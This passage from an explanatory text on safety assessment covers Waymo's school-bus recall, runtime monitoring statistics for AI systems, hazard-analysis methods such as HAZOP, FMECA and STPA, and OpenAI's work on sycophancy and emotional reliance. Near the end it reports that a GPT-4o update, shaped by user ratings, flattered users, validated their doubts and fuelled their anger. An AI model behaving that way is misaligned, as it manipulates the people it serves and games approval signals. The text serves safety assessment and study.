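There is a good case for pooling the records of successive releases. Waymo now drives more than four million miles a week, so a release that ran for a month would cover about 17 million. Human drivers would have about four serious-injury crashes over that distance, while Waymo, at its pooled rate, would have about one every four months. A single release would usually have none, which would reveal little about whether it was better or worse than the one before. Successive releases also come from the same company and share much of their design and testing, so the pooled record measures the results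 of that whole process, including any bad releases. A city deciding whether to admit the service for the next few years has good reason to care about this average, provided the company keeps working in the same way.

The average is much less informative about the release now on the road. If 20 releases each drove the same distance and one had five times the crash rate of the others, the pooled rate would be only 20% higher than the rate of the other 19. The places where the cars drive also change, since Waymo has been expanding to airports and new cities. Waymo shows its results for all locations together and city by city, but readers can't tell from a breakdown by city which release was running.

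A crash average can also miss a specific hazard altogether, because a dangerous manoeuvre counts only if it ends in a crash.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because some cars had stopped for such a bus and then driven on too early. Waymo gave the details in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator.

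Waymo's software had long included a feature to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", such as school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car moved on. The fault came from the interaction between the old feature and the new prediction method, much like the case in which a better component makes a system worse.

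The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo dated the first known event to 22 September and reported 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November. It reported no collisions. Its engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

The events did not affect the crash comparison because none of them involved a crash. Even one more serious-injury crash, making four instead of about three, would only have changed the reduction compared with human drivers from 94% to about 92%.

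Pooled mileage can also make a fault look older than it is. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), issued when the agency opened its investigation in October, noted that Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. Partly for that reason, NHTSA judged that similar earlier incidents were likely. But if Waymo's account is right, the behaviour first appeared with the August release, after those 100 million miles were driven. At two million miles a week, the faulty software would have covered about 14 to 18 million miles before the fix.

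The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were loading and unloading. Waymo declined, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, Axios reported in December 2025. In a statement to The Robot Report, Waymo's chief safety officer cited a rate of pedestrian injury crashes twelve times lower than that of human drivers, but acknowledged that the cars should behave better around buses. That rate was relevant to the service's overall risk, but it could not show whether the fixes worked.

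### After the fix

On 12 January 2026, about two months after Waymo finished installing the fix, one of its cars met a school bus that was picking up students in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that the car stopped and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without a crash.

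This event seems to have had a different cause from the one in the recall report. A car can pass a stopped bus for several reasons, so a fix can remove the intended fault and still leave the hazard.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed. Most incidents could have happened after the fix even if each encounter with a bus had become safer, because the period before the fix lasted only about two months and Waymo's weekly mileage has since doubled. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA's filing marks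 the total number of incidents as confidential, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

The useful figure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, all with unchanged software, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 ends in a violation. That is far more achievable than driving 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo could add staged encounters on a test track. The same figure would allow a fair comparison with human drivers, who also commit this violation. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January.

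Waymo has said that its cars have received no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny also reports. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. If Waymo also released new software during those months, the record covers more than one version, and the newest might have encountered very few buses.

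School buses are one of several hazards that have led Waymo to recall software. In 2026 it also recalled software that could let a car drive into a flooded lane on a fast road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and software that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone, according to NHTSA. Counting clean encounters would be useful for these hazards too, but Waymo could start counting only after somebody had identified the hazards.

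## Detecting in operation that an assessment no longer holds

A safety case contains predictions about how a system will behave in use, and the operator can check them once the system is running. To get a warning before somebody happens to notice a problem, the operator has to decide in advance what to measure and which results would mean that part of the safety case is no longer true.

### From an assumption to an indicator

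In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) start from the finished safety case and ask what could happen in operation to contradict each claim, assumption and item of evidence. For example, if a fleet of cars misses too many objects, that contradicts the claim that the object detector meets its requirement. If someone modifies the cars, the test vehicle may no longer represent them. For each possibility, they define what to monitor, how to judge the result and what should trigger a response. Monitors can be sensors or procedures, such as reading change reports.

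For the factory vehicle, the result might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Assumption in the safety case | Measurement | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person steps into the vehicle's path about once in ten years | Forced stops with a person in the path | Two in twelve months | Inspect the fence and estimate the rate again |
| The camera model detects people within braking distance | People the laser scanners find and the model misses | More than 1 in 100 | Lower the speed and retest the model |
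| The anomaly software catches nine in ten of the model's errors | Errors that raised no alert | More than 6 of the last 30 | Recalculate the collision rate |
| The light stays as it was in testing | Share of dim camera frames | More than 30% in a week | Test the model in the new light |

UL 4600 calls a measurement used to check a safety claim a safety performance indicator. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* explains that each indicator belongs to a particular claim and that a breach of its threshold counts against that claim, so the operator knows which part of the argument to reopen. Lagging indicators count past harm, such as accidents. Leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence detections, can change before anyone is hurt. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, also require an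 exposure, the number of hours or operations over which the operator counts. Without it, a limit of two failures could mean two in ten trips or two in ten thousand.

Ordinary statistical updating can be too slow to lower confidence in a claim after a violation. In the Subjective Logic paper's example, a detector found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones before deployment, or 95.7%. If it then missed ten in a row, adding those misses to the record would lower the estimated detection rate by only about 0.4 percentage points. The paper's method therefore moves confidence from belief to disbelief as soon as a violation occurs, and restores it gradually while there are none. The resulting number is useful as an alarm, but it is no longer an ordinary probability, so multiplying it into a collision estimate would be invalid.

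The cone detector ran in a simulator, which supplied the true position of every cone, but a real road has no such record. The factory does have laser scanners, which provide a second check on whether a person is there.

### Inputs, performance and harm

An operator can watch the inputs to a model, how often the model is right, and how often people come to harm. Inputs are the easiest to watch because they arrive immediately and in large numbers, but a change in them may not matter.

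A common measure of change in inputs is the Population Stability Index. The operator divides the inputs into groups, compares each group's share now with its share at the time of testing, and adds up the results:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If dim frames rise from 20% to 35% of the total, the index is 0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20) − 0.15 × ln(0.65/0.80), or about 0.115. In *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026) propose that hospitals investigate when the index exceeds 0.1 and retrain the model when it exceeds 0.2. They also propose limits on accuracy loss and three alert levels: yellow means investigate, orange means recalibrate, and red means return to the previous version. They expect hospitals to adjust the figures to their own patients and risk tolerance. The retraining rule seems too quick, because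 the factory's camera model may work well in dim light, and retraining it would then invalidate its test results for no benefit.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, want hospitals to test separately for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, describe a case at an Amsterdam hospital where the data changed without a loss of performance. They followed a model that predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will be positive. It ran on 3,035 emergency visits from October 2021 to September 2022. The pandemic was still changing hospital practice, and 328 of the patients had COVID-19, which was absent from the training data. The share of patients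 admitted to hospital fell below its expected range, but the model's performance stayed within limits. Its area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.78, about the same as in earlier validation.

This result rules out a collapse, but a modest decline could have gone unnoticed. The hospital had only about 34 positive cultures a month, so chance alone could move the monthly AUC by about 0.05. The monthly values ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. An appendix extends the charts to February 2023, and these also show no sign of degradation.

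The model also ran in the background, where doctors could not see it. It is meant to identify patients who don't need a culture. If doctors followed its advice, they would stop ordering cultures for those patients, and the hospital would lose the results that could reveal the model's mistakes. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* describes the same problem for software that clears X-rays without a radiologist. There is no human reading to compare with the software's, so the usual audits of disagreement between the two are impossible. The paper suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. A hospital could likewise take cultures from a small random sample of low-risk patients.

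Even when outcomes arrive, they may come too late. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within the next two weeks. The model's operator must wait up to two weeks to learn whether a prediction was right, and longer for complete records. Using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, Subasri and colleagues tested whether they could detect harmful changes without these outcomes. They compared the model's predictions for recent patients with those for earlier patients, using a statistical test that raised an alarm if the two sets differed too much.

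Two hospitals made a change that looked important, switching to a more sensitive version of the troponin blood test for heart damage, but the method detected no shift. At another hospital, the method detected shifts in the number of tests for heart failure and for blood clots, and the model's performance fell for several groups of patients. For those with respiratory disease, the AUC dropped by 0.12. An engineer who watched only for new equipment would have investigated the troponin test and missed the change in how often doctors ordered the other tests.

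Subasri and colleagues then simulated retraining the model whenever the alarm sounded. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. The paper reports an AUC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model, which is hard to believe. The original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the disease groups the paper lists. If the retrained model had reached 0.87, the unchanged one would have scored 0.43, worse than guessing. By comparison, training on data from all the hospitals gained about 0.04, so the 0.44 may be a misplaced decimal point. The study supports the claim that retraining after an alarm can help, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

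The alarm works without outcome data, but retraining the model requires it. Subasri and colleagues retrained on the previous 60 days of data in the best of the settings they tried, partly to allow for delays in recording outcomes. A retrained model is also a new version, which a hospital may use only if the maker's approved plan covers it or the regulator approves it.

### Adding up small signs of harm

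Incidents are the most direct evidence that a system has become less safe, but they are usually few. If a system averages one a month, three in a single month mean little, because chance alone produces three or more in about one month in twelve. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) method adds up small excesses until they are too large to blame on chance. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the formula:

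Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Yₜ − k)

In each month t, the operator adds the number of new incidents, Yₜ, to a running total, Cₜ, and subtracts a reference value, k. The total starts at zero and never falls below it. If the total passes a threshold, h, the operator investigates.

The usual reference value depends on the normal rate, λ₀, and the higher rate that the operator wants to detect, λ₁. For a rate that doubles from one incident a month to two,

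k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀) = (2 − 1) / ln 2 ≈ 1.44

At the normal rate, the total loses 0.44 in an average month and keeps returning to zero. After the rate doubles, it gains 2 − 1.44, or 0.56, in an average month. With a threshold of 4, the alarm therefore takes about 4/0.56, or seven months. One possible run after a doubling is:

| Month | Incidents | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.56 |
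| 2 | 3 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.80 |
| 6 | 1 | 3.36 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.92 (alarm) |

No single month looks unusual. If the rate had stayed at one a month, these settings would produce a false alarm roughly once in ten years. A lower threshold would detect the doubling sooner but cause more false alarms.

A delay of seven months may be acceptable if the incidents are scraped pallets. If they are injuries, about 14 people will have been hurt by then, seven more than at the old rate. The method is of little use for rarer harms. For a fatal accident that normally happens once in ten years, the same calculation gives a delay of about seventy years. An operator therefore has to investigate each severe, rare harm as it occurs, rather than wait for a statistical trend, and watch for more frequent events that precede such harms.

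Near misses are the obvious candidate. If the factory normally has one a day, the same chart would detect a doubling in about a week. But this works only if near misses and collisions rise together. Suppose the factory counts a near miss whenever the laser scanners force a stop. If the scanners start to fail, the factory will record fewer near misses even though collisions have become more likely. The factory would need to test the scanners separately, for instance by moving a dummy into the vehicle's path each week.

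The calculation also assumes that the operator knows the normal rate. An operator who counted 12 incidents in a factory's first year would estimate one a month, but the true rate could easily be 1.5. The running total would then tend to climb even though nothing had changed, and false alarms would be far more frequent than one in ten years. Heidema and colleagues cite a recommendation to collect at least 200 periods of baseline data, which is more than 16 years of monthly counts, and find that even this isn't enough when incidents are very rare. Their method adjusts the threshold to allow for uncertainty about the baseline. A version that also used expert knowledge was tested on past reports of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, among international travellers, and detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm.

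If the baseline period contains no incidents, the standard calculation sets both the reference value and the threshold to zero, so the first incident triggers an alarm. This is the right response to a fatal accident, although Heidema and colleagues treat it as a defect.

### Monitoring in routine use

Dolin and colleagues cite a review finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

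*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 radiology programs it developed itself, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Automated alerts for technical failures go out daily, staff check usage and changes in the data weekly, and each program has a yearly review that includes comments from its users.

The most productive measurement, and one of the simplest, was the number of times each program ran. This count dropped to zero for two programs. In one case, somebody had changed the description attached to certain brain scans, so the software's routing rules no longer sent them for analysis. Staff ran the program on request until they had corrected the rules. In the other case, a change to the computer systems had cut off a program that outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. The clinic already had an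 alternative, so it retired the program.

The third problem was that a program that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing, and each failure looked different. The clinic found the cause only in its annual review, when it compared many failures at once. The program was failing on the large images and thin slices that new CT scanners often produce. When it failed, specialists had to draw the outlines themselves, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. While developing a new model, the clinic stopped sending such images to the program, which in safety-case terms narrowed its operating domain.

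These failures produced no output, so they are easy to count. When a program produces a plausible but wrong outline, the clinic still depends on a person to notice the error. Several of the programs have a formal step in which specialists correct the outlines or radiologists accept or reject them, and staff can report errors in any of the 17.

That safeguard can weaken if people begin to accept the software's answers too readily. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a safety case should state its assumptions about how people will work with a system, and that its owners should monitor them. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried this at two British hospital trusts, using stored chest X-rays. Eight readers accepted or rejected the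 software's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the software stayed level at one trust. At the other, the fitted trend rose from about 70% to 83%, although no single reader crossed the alarm limit. Luis and colleagues did not know the right answers, so they could not tell whether these readers had become too trusting or had learned when the software was reliable. Adding a few X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, including some that the software gets wrong, would help to separate the two.

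### When performance stays good but the argument is false

A system can appear to be doing well after part of its safety case has become false. Denney and Pai call one form of this "practical drift", in which operators relax a safety measure to get more work done, nothing bad happens, and they relax another. Dynamic assurance is meant to catch this by updating the risk calculation with measurements from operation and checking that the risk is still at the approved level.

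Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft that taxis along the centre line of a runway using a camera and a neural network. One safety measure disengages the network when its estimate of the aircraft's position goes wrong. The measure worked in 24 of 32 flight tests (75%), and the safety case allows no more than two failures in ten operations. Suppose the operator then delays the disengagement so that aircraft spend less time on the runway. Judged by the original requirement, the measure fails in four of the next ten operations. Its success rate across the tests and operations is then 30 in 42 (71%). Denney and Pai also raise their estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured. The calculated chance of running off the side of the runway increases from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations, which is still in the same risk category.

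Next, the operator lets aircraft stray further from the centre line and applies the emergency brakes later. The chance of an aircraft leaving the runway rises to 24 per 100,000 operations, which is 15 times the original figure and above the approved limit. The operator would still expect this to happen less than once in 4,000 operations, so for months the only visible effect could be a busier runway.

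The indicator works here only because it still counts failures against the original requirement. If the operator had redefined failure to match the new, later disengagement, the count might have stayed within its limit. The calculation is also too favourable because it includes 32 flight tests from before the operator changed the setting, which describe a measure that no longer exists. The ten operations since the change give a success rate of 60%, though ten are too few for a precise estimate.

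Collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, are well suited to this kind of monitoring because they already measure many of the relevant quantities. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) describes a method that tracks the robot's speed, its distance from parts of a person's body and the direction of the person's head, and converts these measurements into hazard indicators. A robot could use such indicators to slow down when someone comes close while looking away.

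The same data, collected over months, could test the safety case. Suppose the safety case relies on workers facing the robot in 90% of close approaches, and the figure falls to 60% after the factory moves a display screen. The robot slows down each time and nobody is hurt, but one of the two protections, the worker's own attention, is often missing. The argument relied on both, so it no longer holds, and the factory should move the screen back or show that the robot's speed limit is enough by itself.

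Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, derive indicators from the safety case for features such as limits on force and speed. They also propose using a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot, to examine situations that have not yet arisen in operation. They note that practical applications of dynamic safety cases are still rare.

### What monitoring cannot find

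Monitoring detects only what someone decided to measure. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy derive their monitors from the safety case, so each one can be justified, but a hazard missing from the safety case will usually have no monitor. They warn that evidence against a safety case can exist without the operator knowing if nobody has arranged to look for it.

Broad measurements can reveal some hazards that nobody anticipated. For example, a factory that compares a vehicle's camera model with laser scanners can discover that the model misses people in reflective vests. The comparison works whatever the reason the model misses a person, as long as the scanners detect that person. It would not detect other kinds of harm, such as the vehicle blocking a fire exit.

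People can report problems that no indicator covers, so an operator needs to let them describe a problem in their own words and have someone read what they write. The Mayo Clinic does this through error reports and annual reviews.

Keeping the raw records also helps, because when a report reveals a new class of hazard, the operator will want to search old data for earlier cases. The platform used by Luis and colleagues deleted its underlying data after 30 days, and by the time they came to extract the records from one of the two trusts, the data on inputs and on the software's outputs had gone.

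## Adding a new class of hazard to an assessment

Suppose a researcher reports that a patterned sticker on a worker's overalls can hide the worker from camera models like the one in the factory vehicle. Deliberate manipulation of a model's inputs is a new class of hazard, whereas reflective clothing was only a new cause of a hazard already on the factory's list. The same technique could also make the vehicle stop suddenly or avoid an obstacle that isn't there, and anyone who finds a pattern that works can use it again.

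An assessment covers a new class fully only after people have taken it through six stages:

1. Somebody notices a signal that the present list doesn't explain, such as an accident, a complaint or a research result.
2. Assessors name the class and define it. "Deliberate manipulation of inputs" would include the sticker but not a dirty lens.
3. They give it a place in their method, so that assessments of other systems will consider it too.
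4. Engineers devise a test that produces the hazard on purpose, and count the failures.
5. Somebody with the authority to stop a release decides how many failures are acceptable.
6. Operators run the test on systems already in use, which passed their assessments before the test existed.

Naming the class changes the list of hazards, adding a test or threshold changes the method, and testing existing systems may change the findings about them. The factory could protect people before finishing all this by slowing the vehicle down on the day it hears about the stickers. But until a class has both a test and a threshold, nobody has an agreed basis for holding back an unsafe version.

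### New entries in established methods

Chambers shows how assessors could fit new classes of hazard into four established methods, using the factory vehicle as an example. The study is conceptual and is not HSE policy. It covers only hazards that come from AI, not hardware faults.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a system part by part and combines each property with a guide word. In a chemical plant, "no" and "flow" give "no flow", and the team asks what could cause that and what would follow. Chambers adds guide words for learned models, including these three:

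| Guide word | What the vehicle might do | Possible cause | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Treat a reflective floor as open space | Glare, or sensors out of calibration | Check sensor data in real time |
| Overconfidence | Attempt a risky manoeuvre because it overestimates its clearance | Poor validation of the model's confidence scores | Make route planning allow for uncertainty |
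| Drift | Move erratically as its performance declines | Changed surroundings or ageing equipment | Develop software that detects drift |

A guide word prompts the team to ask the same question about every part of the system. For "overconfidence", for example, the team would ask whether the anomaly software might report that all is well in a scene unlike any in its training data. The team still needs someone who can answer the question, and Chambers intends the method for traditional engineers working with AI specialists.

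Failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) extends the failure analysis that Khlaaf criticises. Assessors score each failure for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores. Chambers scores four failures of the vehicle:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the surroundings | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
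| Contaminated training data | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Failing to settle on an action | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Adversarial attack on the sensors | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

The attack ranks last, although it is the most severe. Suppose new techniques make such attacks much easier, and the assessors raise its occurrence score from 2 to 6. The product becomes 10 × 6 × 8, or 480, and the attack moves to the top of the list even though the vehicle hasn't changed. Testing the vehicle would not have revealed the increase, because the occurrence score depends on what other people know how to do. The factory has to follow security research to keep the score current.

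The products are only a rough guide. The scores are rankings, so a product of 480 does not mean three times the risk of 160. In the original table, the attack, which could hide a person, ranks just below a failure whose listed effects are poor routes, erratic movements and longer journeys. A factory that worked down the list would therefore deal with that failure first. It could avoid this by reviewing every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product.

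Engineers call the multiplication of failure rates in the earlier collision estimate layer-of-protection analysis. Chambers also applies it to drift. In this example, drift causes a navigation error that would end in a collision about once in ten years, and the target is no more than one collision in 100,000 years. The four layers of protection are the anomaly software, an operator who can take over remotely, a separate LiDAR system, and an emergency stop button that an operator has to press. The LiDAR system fails one time in a hundred and the others one time in ten:

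0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001

That is one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target. But, as in the earlier estimate, the anomaly software may fail together with the main model. Chambers correctly treats the stop button as independent of the AI, but the button and the remote override both rely on a person. If the same tired operator is responsible for both, the factory should count only one of them.

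| Layers that receive credit | Expected collisions | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| All four | One in 1,000,000 years | Ten times better |
| All except the anomaly software | One in 100,000 years | Exactly on target |
| The LiDAR system and one operator-dependent layer | One in 10,000 years | Ten times worse |

The starting figure is also uncertain, because a factory that has just added drift to its list has no record of how often drift causes errors. If the true rate were once a year, every estimate in the table would be ten times worse. A constant rate doesn't describe drift well either, since the danger grows until someone notices the change.

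This helps explain why Chambers warns that periodic and triggered reviews can both miss risks of this kind. An annual review can miss drift that begins a month later, and a trigger can miss drift in something nobody measures. Chambers sees the adapted methods as a first step that could help with simple AI systems, and wants further work on continuous monitoring.

### Adapting the old methods or replacing them

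Adding guide words and table rows does not change the basic assumptions of these methods. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson argues that those assumptions are no longer complete. The traditional methods attribute accidents to failed parts or deviations from normal conditions, but software can cause an accident by doing exactly what its developers intended, if that behaviour is unsafe in the wider system. Leveson says that attempts to extend the traditional methods to software have not worked in practice.

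Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. While workers were restarting the plant, the liquid ethylbenzene they used to warm the reactors reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. The safety devices worked as designed, but when an automatic protection system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, it also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until a reactor exploded.

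Everyone involved believed the reaction was impossible, because tests had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene. The catalyst's composition had since changed, and nobody had repeated the tests, even though other Shell plants had had similar incidents. A record of which catalyst the tests had used, like the manifests that Jaradat and Graydon propose, could have prompted someone to repeat them, whereas a list of the ways each valve could fail would not have.

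Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which follows from this view, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every command, they ask when giving, withholding or mistiming it would be dangerous, and how that could happen. In the factory, they might find that the laser scanners release the vehicle as soon as its path is clear, so it can set off while a worker is still reaching across for a dropped part. A table of failures might not include this case, because nothing has failed.

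Leveson's best evidence is a comparison at a fertilizer plant. Before the plant started up, an experienced HAZOP team produced 436 recommendations but missed a requirement to shut off a gas supply when another unit tripped. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire later identified its causes with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

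This result is impressive, but it comes from one plant, and the researchers compared the methods on an incident that HAZOP had already missed. Such a comparison can't show how often STPA misses something that HAZOP would find. Leveson, who helped to develop STPA, acknowledges that there have been very few scientific comparisons and that most published ones have weaknesses.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three AI systems: a linear model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learner that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that STPA's steps still work but "require targeted adaptations", which differ between types of model. Their guideline, PHASE, describes these adaptations.

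The analysis also covers the people who build the model. For the sepsis system, it identified a risk that the data team might choose input variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A model that relies on those variables could score well in tests but be useless on the ward, where it is supposed to warn doctors before they suspect sepsis.

STPA begins with a list of losses, which is harder to write for AI than for a chemical plant. For the image generators, the list included loss of creativity and diversity. Rismani and colleagues recommend drawing on published lists of AI harms, industry regulations and discussions with the people affected. A truly new class of hazard will be missing from the published lists, so the discussions matter most for finding one. The researchers showed in three cases that analysts can apply STPA to AI, but they did not test whether it finds more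 hazards than another method.

In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues compared four methods, including FMECA and STPA, in three one-day workshops on automated mining. They concluded that no method was effective alone, and suggested a hybrid that starts with a diagram like the one in STPA. Participants found a simple hazard brainstorm easy to use, but gave the highest overall rating to a method that examines how people might respond to different situations, including by guessing or copying others. The ratings may understate the value of the more demanding methods, because each method had only about 75 minutes and STPA came last each day.

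Adelard's report for ONR, the nuclear regulator, likewise recommends considering the whole system before analysing the hazards of its AI component. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues say that existing safety processes remain sound for autonomous systems but need additional methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

*The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) instead adds a variable to the risk equation to represent how well the AI, its operators and their organisation work together. The variable ranges from just above 0 to 2, and 1 leaves the risk unchanged. In the paper's example, while a ship is refuelling, an AI system warns operators up to 200 seconds before leaking hydrogen reaches a flammable concentration. If the operators didn't understand the system's limits, the variable would be higher, and so would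 the risk.

The idea is useful as a prompt, but Flehmig and colleagues don't specify how to combine the measurements behind the variable. If the variable works as a multiplier, its upper limit also looks too low, because it could at most double the risk. In the drift example, removing the credit for one operator-dependent layer raised the risk tenfold.

STPA does not produce a figure to compare with a target of one in 100,000 years, because Leveson defines risk by how well the controls work rather than by the probability of failure. A factory with such a target still needs a calculation like Chambers's. But that calculation is valid only if the layers are independent, and the fertilizer study found that the HAZOP team had not adequately considered common causes that could make layers fail together. It makes sense to use STPA to check which layers are independent, and then to multiply only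 the failure rates of those layers.

### Sycophancy at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model's responses validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

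The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. This fits Leveson's account of accidents, since each change did roughly what its developers intended and the problem came from the combination.

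OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the release process had no test for it. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI weighed their unease against good results in its automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, and went ahead with the release.

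The trial was falsely reassuring because it measured whether people liked the model. People often like to hear agreement, so a model's results in such a trial can improve as it becomes more sycophantic.

Thresholds were missing as well. The tests that could block a release mostly dealt with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block a release. After withdrawing the update, it began adding sycophancy tests to the release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement. This rule suits a class of hazard too new to have a good test. However, nobody overruled the favourable figures in April, and the rule works only if someone is willing to do so.

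OpenAI adds that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. This change in use made the hazard more serious, regardless of any update.

### Tests for emotional reliance

A related class, emotional reliance, took longer to reach the release tests. OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) announced that the standard tests for future models would include emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. It described a process of defining the problem, measuring it, checking the definitions with outside experts, changing the model and measuring again.

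The definition has to separate healthy use from signs that someone is becoming attached to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This is harder to judge than whether a camera has missed a pedestrian. Clinicians who rated the model's responses in sensitive conversations agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If each rated half the responses undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 74% agreement is only about halfway between chance and complete agreement. A pass mark such as 95% would imply more precision than these judgements have.

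Such conversations are also rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.03% of messages indicate heightened attachment, or 300 in a million. A detector that finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 270 messages correctly and nearly 10,000 by mistake. If its false-alarm rate rose to 1.1%, it would flag about 1,000 more messages, over three times the number of real cases. The count of flagged messages could therefore change a great deal even if users behaved as before. Partly for this reason, OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen for their difficulty.

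OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model on these and older tests. The scores show the share of responses that an automated grader did not find to break OpenAI's rules:

| Test | Version of 15 August | Version of 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
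| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The new tests did not exist when the August version came out, so OpenAI ran them on it afterwards. Testing a released system in this way can show that it falls short of a newer standard. OpenAI had earlier reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, but that comparison did not show whether GPT-5 was good enough.

The table probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of conversations, but in different ones. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first would score zero and the second would score 100%, although they fail equally often overall. This selection of cases can't explain the whole gain, since OpenAI also estimates that undesirable responses on emotional reliance fell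 by about 80% in real use.

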